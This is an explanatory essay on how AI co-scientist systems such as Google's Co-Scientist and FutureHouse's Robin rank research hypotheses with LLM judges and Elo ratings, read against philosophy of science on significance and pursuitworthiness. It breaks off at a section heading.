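# How AI co-scientist systems rank research hypotheses, and how far that ranking is a delegated judgment of significance

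## From a research goal to a ranked list of hypotheses

An AI co-scientist system uses language models to propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses for a goal that a person has set. A scientist might ask for existing drugs that could work against a particular leukaemia. Hours or days later, the system returns a list of hypotheses, best-rated first, each with a rationale and usually a suggested experiment. The scientist reads the first few and tests some of them in the laboratory.

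Laboratory time is scarce, so a hypothesis ranked ninetieth on that list will probably never be tested. Scientists used to choose for themselves which ideas deserved that time, partly by judging significance, meaning how much the answer to a question would matter for understanding or for practical ends. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in science, already lists the assessment of novelty and significance as a stage of automated discovery, between having ideas and running experiments. How much of the scientist's judging is now done by the software depends on how it turns the typed request into the finished list.

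### The common loop

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. This ability lets it answer questions, summarise papers and write code. An agent is a language model inside another program that gives it tools and acts on its output. For example, if the model writes a search query, the program runs the search and feeds the results back to the model. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and, within that stage, selects the next action itself instead of leaving the choice to a person. Several agents can share a job, and such a "team" is often one model given several sets of instructions.

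In the usual loop, a person states a goal, and agents search the literature and generate far more hypotheses than anyone will test. Other agents criticise the hypotheses, looking for errors and for earlier papers with the same idea. The system ranks those that remain and shows a person a shortlist of the top entries. Someone then tests one or more of these in an experiment, and the results may feed into another round.

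Machines that choose experiments are older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace them back to the Robot Scientist of 2004, which formed hypotheses about yeast genetics, tested them and interpreted the results. Its successor Adam made what they count as the first autonomous machine discovery, in 2009, and a later machine, Eve, looked for new uses for drugs. These machines worked in narrow fields, and their designers built them to test the hypotheses they proposed. A language model can propose hypotheses about almost anything, and many of them would take weeks or months to check. The choice of which ones to check therefore has to be made beforehand, from text alone.

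Three systems recur in the debate about that choice.

Google's Co-Scientist is a system of AI agents that write, review, compare and rewrite hypotheses and give the scientist a ranked list. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a preprint that became a *Nature* paper in May 2026. Its developers have tried it mainly on biomedical problems such as leukaemia and liver fibrosis.

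The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners, does machine learning research, where an experiment is a program it can run itself. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report that the system goes from an idea to a finished manuscript, and that one of three manuscripts they submitted to a conference workshop scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

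Robin, a system built by FutureHouse, takes the name of a disease, proposes a laboratory assay, and then proposes drugs to test in it. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin* how the system led them to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

Co-Scientist and Robin follow the loop closely. The AI Scientist can run its experiments without people, so it can skip the shortlist and directly test the ideas that pass its filter.

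### Seven decisions between an aim and an experiment

Accounts of who does the thinking differ, sometimes about the same system. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the *Nature* papers on Co-Scientist and Robin, reports both teams as emphasising that a scientist would always be in the loop. In FutureHouse's own announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write that people carried out the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The two descriptions are less far apart than they sound. A loop contains many choices, and a person can make some of them and leave the others to the software. At least seven lie between an aim and an experiment:

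1. Setting the aim. Somebody picks the disease, the mechanism or the subfield, and so decides what kind of answer would count as progress. In all three systems a person does this.
2. Fixing the criteria. Novelty, plausibility, feasibility, safety and practical value are all candidates, and a quality that nobody lists may get no attention at all. Developers can supply a default list, which users may be able to amend.
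3. Weighing the criteria against each other. Bold ideas tend to be less plausible and cheap experiments tend to teach less, so a list of criteria settles little until somebody decides how much of one to give up for another.
4. Discarding ideas. Filters remove hypotheses that look flawed, unsafe or already published, often before any comparison takes place.
5. Ordering the rest.
6. Choosing which ideas get further work. Computing time is limited too. A system may spend it on rewriting promising hypotheses, combining them, or compiling a longer literature report on each.
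7. Choosing what to test. This commits money, materials and people's time, and it is the point at which a scientist most visibly takes part.

How the criteria are weighted can change which hypothesis ranks first, but the weighting is easy to overlook because nobody has to write it down. For example, a bold hypothesis might score 9 out of 10 for novelty and 4 for plausibility, while a safer one scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, the bold one leads by 6.5 to 6.0. If plausibility counts twice, the safer one leads by 6.3 to 5.7. A scoring formula states the weights, so a scientist can object to them. If a prompt lists the criteria and asks for one overall winner, as Co-Scientist's comparison prompts do, the model makes the trade-off internally, and the only record of it is whatever reasoning the model writes out.

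A scientist who distrusts a ranking can read further down the list, but can't find a hypothesis that a filter has removed. When a system writes improved versions of its early winners, they enter the next comparison with more evidence and detail, while a hypothesis that lost its first comparisons stays as it was. By the time a person chooses what to test, the system's filtering and revision have determined which hypotheses remain and how well each one reads.

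### LLM judges

The ranking is usually done by an LLM judge, a language model that scores each idea or picks the better of two. Its prompt contains the research goal, the criteria and the hypotheses, sometimes with earlier reviews, and it returns some reasoning and a verdict in a fixed, machine-readable format. LLM judges are attractive because they save experts' time. Ten hypotheses make 45 possible pairs and thirty make 435, and few experts would make that many comparisons for one research question.

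Developers tend to prefer judging which of two hypotheses is better to scoring each one separately. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for hypothesis generation, explains that absolute scores cluster near the top of the scale and so don't distinguish well between good ideas. A judge that must pick a winner has to separate the two hypotheses, but this can exaggerate the difference when they are nearly equal, so the benchmark lets its judge declare a tie and distinguish a clear win from a narrow one.

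The results of pairwise comparisons also depend on which hypothesis comes first in the prompt. *BioDisco* (2025), which describes another hypothesis-generating system, included this effect in its statistical analysis. Comparisons on novelty and verifiability favoured the hypothesis shown first, while those on relevance and significance showed no detectable order bias. Gottweis and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards the second hypothesis, when they used a simple comparison prompt. The direction evidently varies with the set-up, so a single fixed correction would not work for every system. *Before the Action* runs every comparison twice with the order swapped and averages the two results.

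The choice of judging model also matters, because a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the hypotheses may well miss that model's errors. In the Co-Scientist study, Gemini 2.0 models both wrote and compared the hypotheses. Ghareeb and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to write them and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge them. Using another company's model probably only partly solves the problem, because all of these models have learned from much of the same literature.

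### From verdicts to ratings

A long list of hypotheses produces a heap of verdicts, often with many pairs missing. Counting wins summarises such a heap poorly, because one hypothesis may have met only weak opponents. Chess has the same difficulty, and Arpad Elo devised a rating system for it that the world chess and football federations both use today. Each player carries a number R. Before a match between A and B, the ratings give A an expected score:

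E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With equal ratings the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises it to 0.64 and a lead of 400 points to 0.91. After the match, set S_A to 1 if A won and to 0 if A lost, and then:

new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets how far a single result can shift a rating. An upset shifts the ratings more than a win that they already predicted.

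A match between two hypotheses is a single verdict from the judge. Co-Scientist gives each new hypothesis a rating of 1200. This example assumes K = 32. Hypotheses A and B both start at 1200, so each has an expected score of 0.5. The judge picks A, which gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and moves to 1216, while B drops to 1184. A new hypothesis, C, then enters at 1200 and meets A. A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−16/400)), or about 0.523. The judge picks C, so A loses 32 × 0.523, about 16.7 points, and falls to roughly 1199. C now ranks first after a single match. Finally, B meets C and wins.

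| After this verdict | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1200.0 | 1200.0 | 1200.0 |
| A beats B | 1216.0 | 1184.0 | 1200.0 |
| C beats A | 1199.3 | 1184.0 | 1216.7 |
| B beats C | 1199.3 | 1201.5 | 1199.2 |

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, comes at the same verdicts from the other end. It supposes that every item i has a fixed positive strength β_i and that

P(i beats j) = β_i / (β_i + β_j)

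An item with three times another's strength has a three-in-four chance of beating it. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts, taken together, most probable.

Elo estimates these same strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a rating R corresponds to a strength β = 10^(R/400). Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry fraction by β_A gives 1/(1 + β_B/β_A). Substituting the ratings turns this into 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), which is Elo's formula for A's expected score. A strength ratio of three to one corresponds to a gap of about 191 points.

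The update rule follows from the model as well. The logarithm of the probability of one verdict is

S_A ln E_A + (1 − S_A) ln(1 − E_A)

and its slope with respect to R_A works out as (ln 10/400)(S_A − E_A). The bracket is the one in Elo's update. It gives the direction in which to move A's rating so that the verdict just observed becomes more probable, and K absorbs the constant in front. In other words, Elo climbs towards the Bradley–Terry strengths one match at a time, using each verdict once and then forgetting it. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, derives the equivalence and shows that it holds exactly only for the S-shaped logistic curve in the formula above. Elo's original version used the normal curve, for which the match is approximate. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) had already identified K as a learning rate, the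 size of the step that an algorithm takes after each new observation.

Elo updates ratings one match at a time, so they depend on the order of the matches, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, points out. In the example, if C beats A first and A beats B afterwards, A finishes at 1200.7 instead of 1199.3, even though the verdicts are the same. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the verdicts at once, so their order doesn't affect the result. Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, which suit a tournament that new hypotheses keep joining. Robin collects its verdicts first and then fits Bradley–Terry strengths.

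The choice of K is also a compromise. A larger K lets a strong newcomer rise faster, but it also lets a single odd verdict change the ranking more. Szczecinski notes that steps below 0.1 in the model's natural units usually work well. On the 400-point scale that means a K below about 17, so the assumed 32 is somewhat high. Ratings can also adjust too slowly. When Szczecinski examined six years of the men's football ranking, the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not settled. A hypothesis that enters a tournament late and plays only a few matches is in a similar position, and a rating near 1200 may mean only that the judge has hardly compared it with others.

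The last row of the table shows a limit that better estimation can't remove. A beat B, C beat A, and B beat C. Each has one win and one loss, so a Bradley–Terry fit makes all three equal, and B's small Elo lead comes only from the order of play. Verdicts can form a cycle like this for sensible reasons. The judge may have picked A over B for its novelty, C over A for its feasibility, and B over C for its detail. Both methods rank items by a single score, so a disagreement between criteria is treated as noise or a tie. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has assumptions and limitations but still consider it a good proxy for relative ranking.

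### What a rating measures

The formulas use only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every hypothesis's rating would not change any prediction. The starting rating is therefore arbitrary. Co-Scientist starts at 1200, while *PsychePass* (2026), which uses the same scale to rate how well language models act as therapists, starts at 100.

A rating also depends on the pool. Each match moves points from one hypothesis to the other, so if every hypothesis enters at 1200, the average stays at 1200 whether the hypotheses are trivial or brilliant. A rating of 1400 means that the hypothesis should beat a 1200-rated rival from the same tournament about 76 times in 100. The same hypothesis would have a lower rating among stronger rivals. Ratings from separate tournaments, such as one about leukaemia and one about soil chemistry, therefore cannot be compared.

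A rating also depends on the judge. In a tournament of hypotheses, S_A is a language model's verdict, not a result determined by rules as in chess. The ratings summarise those verdicts, including any bias towards confident prose or whichever text came second. More matches make the summary more precise without making the judge any better, so a rating that climbs during a run is evidence of better hypotheses only if the judge can recognise them. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for choosing experiments, describes Co-Scientist in similar terms, as a search through hypotheses written in ordinary language and scored by an internal LLM judge, with no likelihood, no probabilities over the candidate mechanisms, and laboratory validation outside the system. The Elo formula does contain a likelihood, as the derivation shows, but it is the likelihood of the judge's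 verdicts and involves no experimental data.

The size of a gap also doesn't measure how much better one hypothesis is. A competent judge will nearly always prefer a hypothesis that, if true, would lead to a cure for a disease over one that would save a technician an afternoon. If two hypotheses are almost identical but one lacks a control experiment, the judge will pick the more careful version just as reliably. The gap will be equally wide in both cases.

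## What makes a hypothesis worth pursuing

Most choices between research hypotheses require a view of what makes an answer matter. A hypothesis about how cells divide may help no patient for decades, while a small improvement to an existing drug could help thousands next year. Anyone who ranks the two has to weigh how much each answer matters against the odds of getting it and the time and money the search would take.

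### Significant truths

Scientists are selective about which truths they pursue. Brown (2010) points out in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* that there are infinitely many truths about what his office has contained and where each thing stood. Nobody would fund a researcher to record them, however accurately. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that science aims at significant truth, and that significance depends on people's interests as well as on nature.

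Kitcher's argument, as Brown presents it, starts with maps. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out hills, but a topographic map that shows the hills is no help in changing trains. No atlas could serve every purpose, because only the territory itself contains that much information. Science is selective in the same way, and which results count as significant depends on the practical interests and history of the people doing the selecting.

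Kitcher finds no good way to explain why a truth is significant without referring to human purposes. He asks what would be so valuable about having the laws of nature, or truths that unify many phenomena, and finds that the answer depends on those purposes too. *Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus 2008) explains why leading to further truths doesn't make a truth significant either. A truth that helps people catalogue trivia is still unimportant, so the further truths would have to be significant themselves, and their significance would also need explaining. Counting the further truths doesn't help, since most inquiries could turn up infinitely many.

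Whether it is worth a year's work to find out if a drug kills leukaemia cells depends on what people want, though the answer itself does not.

Kitcher traces significance to two sources. An answer has practical significance if it serves an aim such as treating a disease, and epistemic significance if it satisfies curiosity about the world. Magnus gives the example of a child looking up at a fossil *Tyrannosaurus*. Studying dinosaurs may help geologists find minerals, but that isn't why the child wants to know about dinosaurs.

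Most research is significant because of what it contributes to other research or to practical goals. Biologists ask how genes switch off because the answer helps explain cell division, which helps explain how an organism develops. Kitcher draws these connections as a "significance graph", with arrows linking questions, claims, techniques and practical goals. The graph shows where a project's significance comes from but, as Magnus notes, not how much it has, so it can't be used to rank projects.

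The same project can have both kinds of significance in very different amounts. In *Organizing Inquiry* and the next chapter of his 2001 book, Kitcher discusses the sequencing of the human genome, whose champions promised the US Congress medical breakthroughs. He writes that for most of the scientists, the deeper motive was to help biologists study physiology and development, with medical benefits coming much later. A judge who cared only about treatments within ten years and a judge who cared only about understanding could both have approved the project, but they would have disagreed about which experiments to run next.

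Curiosity is the weak point of this account. Brown doubts that people will agree, without further reasons, on what is interesting, and he applies Kitcher's own test to curiosity by asking what is so valuable about satisfying it. Kitcher later changed his position. According to Brown's review of Kitcher's 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, the earlier account let scientists determine significance and brought in moral and political values only when society set the research agenda. In the 2011 book, the significant problems are those that a fair and well-informed discussion would single out, considering all the relevant values from the start.

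Kitcher calls the result of such a discussion well-ordered science. He imagines representatives of every point of view in a society. They learn what each line of research might achieve, which corrects preferences based on ignorance, and they explain to one another what they want and why. Together they list the outcomes they want, weighted by how much they want each one. Disinterested experts then estimate the chance that each project would deliver each outcome. For every possible budget, an arbitrator finds the spread of projects with the highest expected utility within agreed moral limits. Expected utility is the total value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Finally, the representatives choose a budget and an agenda, by vote if they have to. Science is well-ordered if its actual institutions arrive at the agenda this meeting would have chosen, though Kitcher doesn't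 propose that anyone hold the meeting.

In this procedure, experts supply the probabilities and the deliberators supply the values, because a lifetime spent studying leukaemia gives a person no special authority on how much a cure matters compared with an explanation. An LLM judge that picks the better of two hypotheses makes both kinds of judgment in one step.

Kitcher's standard also applies to the agenda, not to whoever produced it. Magnus even speculates that a benevolent central office might come closest to meeting it, and by the same reasoning a program might. Brown's review contrasts this with the view of the philosopher John Dewey, who would have wanted people to actually take part, even if the resulting agenda was further from the ideal. Keren (2013) argues in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* that there is no reason to adopt the ideal at all. The disagreement over participation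 matters for delegation because, if only the agenda counts, a scientist loses nothing by handing the choice to a system that chooses well.

### Pursuing without believing

Judging a question significant is different from deciding what to do about it. The philosopher Larry Laudan treated that decision separately in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), where he distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Fischer (2025) explains the distinction in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, for example when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to volunteers, while pursuing it means working on it. Scientists often have good reason to pursue a theory that deserves less belief than its rivals. Otherwise no new theory could get started, since a new theory has nearly always passed fewer tests than the one it might replace.

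Laudan proposed choosing which theory to accept by comparing how many problems each had solved and how important those problems were. He proposed choosing which to pursue by comparing their rates of progress, so a young approach that was solving problems quickly could be worth pursuing even if an older one had solved more. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, offer a counterexample. Work on general relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived strongly. Under Laudan's rule, it would not have been worth pursuing during those thirty years, although a field can progress slowly simply because few people work on it.

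The rule also depends on knowing which problems are important. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), Laudan admitted that his approach still needed unambiguous criteria for weighting problems.

A century earlier, Charles Sanders Peirce had treated the choice of hypotheses as a matter of economy. Hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", he wrote, while checking any one of them takes a great deal of time, energy and money. Duerr and Fischer take the passage from a 2008 article by Daniel McKaughan and build on it. To judge whether an idea is worth pursuing ("pursuitworthy", as philosophers now say), they compare the expected gain in knowledge with the resources required. The expected gain depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the project is to reach them.

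Any criterion for choosing which hypotheses to pursue has to include the value of the results. *What Should We Do in Science?*, a University of Turku blog post, lists several proposed criteria, including one drawn from McKaughan's article, which is to pursue the idea that is most likely to be true for the least effort. Taken literally, that criterion would lead all researchers to confirm the obvious.

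Peirce's approach easily ranks two experiments that differ only in cost or only in expected gain, by preferring the lower cost or the larger gain. Usually they differ in both. Fischer acknowledges that the approach then needs further assumptions about what counts as a gain in the field and how much cost a gain justifies.

### Novelty, plausibility and feasibility

Developers of AI co-scientist systems often ask a judge to consider novelty, plausibility and feasibility alongside significance. The four can come apart completely.

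A hypothesis can be novel without being worth pursuing. Presumably nobody has counted the commas in every leukaemia paper published in 1987, so a hypothesis about the total would pass any search for earlier work, but it would be worthless. A gap in the literature may mean that nobody thought of the question, or that everyone who thought of it chose more worthwhile work, and searching for earlier papers doesn't reveal which.

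A true result can stop being significant. Before anyone knew what caused syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, because a pattern might have hinted at the cause and at a treatment. Magnus notes that the question stopped being significant once scientists had found the bacterium. Any seasonal pattern was as real as before, so a judge rating only its plausibility would have had no reason to change the rating.

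Plausibility and significance can also conflict. Galileo's research programme was badly at odds with accepted knowledge, so a panel that scored it for agreement with that knowledge would have rejected it. Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, allows that his ideal deliberators might prefer a risky project with enormous potential to a safer one with modest benefits.

How much risk a team should take depends partly on what other scientists are doing. Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want the structure of an important molecule and have two methods, one dependable and one risky. Suppose that one team using the dependable method has a 60 per cent chance of success, and that a second team using the same method would raise this to 65 per cent. The risky method has only a 20 per cent chance, independent of the first. If the second team tries it, the chance that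 somebody succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 68 per cent. The second team should therefore choose the risky method, even though it would come last in a ranking by chance of success. Scoring each hypothesis separately doesn't account for what other teams are doing, and if many laboratories start from the top of similar lists, they may all choose the dependable method.

Feasibility is a matter of degree. String theory, which describes the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings, addresses some of the deepest questions in physics but is extremely hard to test experimentally. Duerr and Fischer argue that when no scientist yet has the skills or tools to tackle a question, what counts is how much effort and money it would take to acquire them. It may take little if a neighbouring field already has the right technique. Low feasibility can therefore be a reason to build an instrument.

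A null hypothesis, which says that there is no effect or no difference, can be well worth testing even if it sounds dull. Suppose doctors routinely add a certain drug to the treatment for a type of leukaemia. The hypothesis that the drug does nothing is worth testing because, if it is true, patients can be spared the side effects. The search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, before the particle's discovery in 2012, was a similar case on a larger scale. Physicists strongly agreed that ruling the particle out would also advance the field, and some argued that this would be the more interesting result. Fischer calls this a no-lose situation. The experiment was worth doing whatever it found, so its value did not depend on how likely the particle was to exist.

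### How the weights decide the order

A small calculation shows how much depends on values. Give each hypothesis a chance of success p, a value for understanding U, a practical value V and a cost C, and let w be the weight placed on understanding, between 0 and 1:

score = p × [w × U + (1 − w) × V] − C

Here are three invented hypotheses about a leukaemia, with invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | p | U | V | C |
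|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an approved heart drug slows the disease | 0.50 | 10 | 60 | 4 |
| B: a blood protein predicts which patients will relapse | 0.40 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| C: the cancer cells survive by an unknown kind of signalling | 0.25 | 100 | 10 | 6 |

A hospital might care mostly about treatment and set w at 0.2. Hypothesis A then has a value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 and a score of 0.5 × 50 − 4 = 21. An institute for basic research might set w at 0.8.

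| Hypothesis | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 6 |
| B | 11 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 14.5 |

The order reverses completely, even though the hospital and the institute agree about every probability, every cost, and how much each hypothesis would contribute to understanding and to treatment. More data would therefore not resolve their disagreement. A much smaller gap than the one between 0.2 and 0.8 can also reverse the order, which is A, B, C at w = 0.59 and C, B, A at w = 0.65.

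The formula also gives a failed test no value, which the Higgs case shows is wrong. Adding (1 − p) × N, where N is the value of a clear negative answer, corrects this. If ruling out the unknown signalling were worth 20 to the hospital, C's score there would rise from 1 to 16 and overtake B's, assuming negative answers about A and B were worth nothing.

Subtracting the cost requires its own value judgment, because somebody has to decide how many points a month of laboratory time is worth. Kitcher thinks problems of this kind have no general solution. Significance varies with context, so there can be no fixed rate for trading it against the chance of being right.

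### Do experts use a score at all?

Working scientists may find these tables absurd, since an experienced researcher reads a proposal as a whole and judges whether it is promising without scoring its parts. Duerr and Fischer largely agree. They describe judgments about pursuit as deliberation that usually can't be turned into a calculation, and they expect competent people to disagree, because scientists may rank the merits of a theory differently or mean different things by the same merit. For instance, Copernicus's model of the solar system explained the general pattern of the planets' motions more simply than the Earth-centred model did, but it was about as laborious to use for exact predictions, so whether it was the simpler theory depended on what one wanted to do with it.

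This is a good objection to the formula as a description of how researchers think, but it doesn't remove the problem the formula exposes. A researcher who judges holistically still has to choose whether to test A or C first, and the agreed facts about the leukaemia don't settle that. Whichever she chooses, she has placed some value on treatment relative to understanding, at least in this case.

Colleagues can also check her choices without being given a formula. Duerr and Fischer require a judge's trade-offs to fit that judge's verdicts on other cases, especially clear ones. If she puts the heart drug first this month and turns down a very similar proposal the next, a colleague can ask what the difference was. She may have a good answer, such as that practical value counts for more when a disease has no treatment. In that case, no single value of w would describe her judgment, even if it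 was sensible.

The objection does apply to software that uses the same weights everywhere. But a system with no scoring formula, such as Co-Scientist, still weighs its criteria. Ranking hypotheses by a proxy for significance, such as predicted citations, in effect sets weights too.

### Can anyone tell in advance?

Jamie Shaw, a philosopher of science, raises a more basic doubt, taken from Paul Feyerabend. Scientists judge a proposal by what they currently know, but a really successful project may overturn some of that knowledge, including the standards they used to judge it. The right standards would be the ones available afterwards. People can therefore tell only in retrospect whether research was worth pursuing, according to a passage quoted in *What Should We Do in Science?*.

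Kitcher had already conceded part of this. In 2001 he wrote that the value people assign to a discovery may differ radically before and after it is made. In 2013 he gave an example: an effort to reform the church calendar led Copernicus, a canon lawyer, to revise astronomy, a benefit the reformers would not have expected.

Shaw has outlined a system that would distribute research funding by lottery, but Kitcher thinks it would be foolish to choose at random just because the future is uncertain. Families and governments plan under uncertainty all the time and revise their plans as they learn more.

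The blog post's more specific reply is that people can often predict that a project will answer its question without predicting the answer. For example, they can see that the present experiments have a good chance of settling whether fusion power will be commercially useful, without knowing whether it will be. Shaw himself accepts that the future of science can be predicted with some success in some contexts.

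That concession suggests that a ranking made in advance deserves most trust for hypotheses like A. Scientists already have ways to measure whether a drug slows a leukaemia, and they know roughly what a positive result would be worth to patients. Hypothesis C could change what biologists think is worth measuring, so any value assigned to it today is much closer to a guess. Asking Co-Scientist for new uses of existing drugs produces hypotheses like A, so even an excellent record on those requests would be little evidence of how well the system ranks hypotheses like C.

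## What Google's Co-Scientist decides between goal and shortlist

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate Co-Scientist with a research goal about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. The scientist asks for a novel hypothesis about the cause of ALS, with a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment. The cause should involve the phosphorylation of a protein in the nuclear pore complex, the ring of proteins through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. Phosphorylation is the attachment of phosphate groups, which cells use to switch proteins on and off.

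A scientist who types this goal has already chosen the disease, the part of the cell and the kind of chemical change. A drug, a blood test and an unknown form of signalling would never compete under a goal this narrow, as they might if someone asked only for promising work on leukaemia. A wider goal leaves more for the system to decide. The supplement to the *Nature* paper contains prompts and pseudocode (a plain-language outline of the program), so we can follow the ALS goal through the system and see where each choice is made.

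### Turning the request into criteria

Before any agent proposes a hypothesis, a language model converts the request into a research plan configuration with three parts: preferences for the kind of answer wanted, attributes that a good hypothesis should have, and constraints that it must meet. For the ALS goal, the preferences are a novel hypothesis and a detailed mechanism, the only attributes are "Novelty, Feasibility", and the constraints are that the hypothesis must be correct and novel.

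Both attributes echo the scientist's wording. A scientist who types "novel" may mean little more than "don't tell me what I already know", but later prompts then use the word as one of two named qualities for comparing hypotheses. A request for the explanation that would matter most to patients would presumably have produced different attributes.

The developers chose the five default criteria that underlie the attributes, and importance is not a separate criterion among them. Hypotheses should be aligned with the research goal, plausible, novel, testable within the scientist's constraints, and safe. Plausible means free of obvious flaws, with any conflict with established knowledge stated openly.

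Leaving importance out of the criteria is defensible if the goal is important, because a good answer to an important question is usually important too. But answers to the same question can differ greatly in importance. Suppose one hypothesis would explain a rare inherited form of ALS and another would explain most cases. Both could be new, plausible and testable with the same equipment, but the second would matter to far more patients. An LLM judge might still prefer the second because it answers the question more fully, but nothing in "Novelty, Feasibility" covers that reason.

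### Writing and discarding hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) describes a Supervisor agent that manages the configuration, assigns tasks and allocates computing resources. The first task goes to the Generation agent, which can search the web, read papers and build a hypothesis from them. It can also simulate a discussion among experts, in which the model proposes three hypotheses, criticises them and finishes with a single refined one. The discussion prompt lists utility and practicality among the points to consider. The system therefore does some selection, with some regard for usefulness, before a hypothesis joins the pool.

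The Reflection agent then acts as a peer reviewer. Its initial review covers correctness, quality, novelty and safety without a literature search, so that the system can discard unsuitable ideas with little computation. The model therefore has to judge novelty from memory. A later review can catch the mistake if the model passes a hypothesis that somebody published last year, but a good hypothesis rejected as flawed or already known gets no later review. Ideas that conflict with what the model learned in training are probably the most likely to be wrongly rejected.

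Hypotheses that survive get a full review, in which the agent searches the literature, examines the reasoning and reports which parts are already known. A further check, deep verification, breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and tests each one separately. An invented hypothesis about ALS might be that an enzyme adds a phosphate to a pore protein, the pore then blocks a repair protein from entering the nucleus, and the nerve cell dies. The agent would check whether motor nerve cells contain the enzyme, whether the pore protein has a site for the phosphate, and whether a phosphate there would obstruct transport through the pore. If the cells lack the enzyme, the hypothesis fails. If only the choice of repair protein is wrong, the hypothesis can survive in a corrected form, perhaps with a different repair protein.

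Co-Scientist also runs two other reviews. In one, it searches published papers for puzzling observations that the hypothesis would explain better than existing accounts do. In the other, it describes the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, looking for steps that would fail.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the *Nature* paper, reports that most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses. The system can consult databases such as ChEMBL, for drug-like molecules, and UniProt, for proteins. This verification mainly concerns whether a hypothesis is true, new and testable. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, which documents the business version, says that the Reflection agent examines "correctness, quality, and safety". Of these criteria, only quality leaves much room for considering importance.

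A Proximity agent groups the hypotheses by similarity, removes duplicates, and helps arrange the matches in the tournament that follows.

### Which hypotheses meet, and on what terms

The Ranking agent, which runs the tournament, favours matches between similar hypotheses and gives more matches to newcomers and to hypotheses near the top. Favouring newcomers makes sense because their ratings are uninformative at first, and favouring leaders concentrates matches where the order matters most.

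The preference for similar pairs can also keep the ratings from showing that the judge favours one group of hypotheses over another. Suppose half the ALS hypotheses propose an overactive enzyme as the cause, half propose the pore's structure, and every match takes place within one half. Since a match only moves points from one hypothesis to the other, both halves keep the same average rating, even if the judge would prefer every enzyme hypothesis to every structural one. The best structural hypothesis could then reach the shortlist by beating other weak structural hypotheses.

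Co-Scientist favours similar pairs without requiring them, so matches between the groups can correct the ratings, though only slowly if they are rare.

Near-identical hypotheses usually have near-identical significance, so a judge comparing them will tend to decide on evidence, detail or the quality of the experiment. Dissimilar hypotheses differ more in significance, but the match rule pairs them less often. The rule may also have a benefit, since it can keep different lines of explanation near the top of the list. Kitcher's example of chemists illustrates the value of such variety, because they did better as a group when one team tried the riskier method.

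In most matches, the model chooses the better hypothesis in a single reply. It receives the goal, the preferences, both hypotheses and a review of each, and compares the hypotheses on the listed attributes. The prompt instructs it to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, because separate reviews may not use the same scale.

The system decides matches between top-ranked hypotheses by simulated debate. The model writes a discussion among imagined experts, usually three to five turns long and never more than ten, and then picks a winner. The prompt lists correctness, utility, detail, novelty and "desirability for implementation" as criteria, and specifies that only one of the two hypotheses can be implemented. These debates are the closest the system comes to judging which hypothesis is worth pursuing, rather than which is more likely to be true.

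"Desirability for implementation" could mean that the result would help patients, that the experiment would be cheap, or that a laboratory would enjoy doing the work. The prompt doesn't define the phrase or weight it against novelty or correctness, so the model interprets and weighs it anew in each debate. One model also writes what every expert says. The discussion may bring out considerations a quick verdict would miss, but it doesn't add independent opinions the way a second human reviewer would.

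Only leading hypotheses go to debate, so the order in which the criteria apply can affect the result. The following example uses two invented hypotheses, with marks out of ten.

| Hypothesis | Novelty | Feasibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: a common enzyme that existing drugs can block | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| E: an unusual change that no drug can reach | 8 | 6 | 3 |

D wins by 21 to 17 when all three qualities count equally, but E wins by 14 to 11 on novelty and feasibility alone. If D loses several early matches judged this way, it may never reach the debates it would have won on utility. The judge doesn't add up marks, and it may well infer from the goal in its prompt that ALS patients need treatments. But utility appears by name only in the late matches, so it can't be relied on to keep a hypothesis from losing the early ones.

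### Which hypotheses get further work

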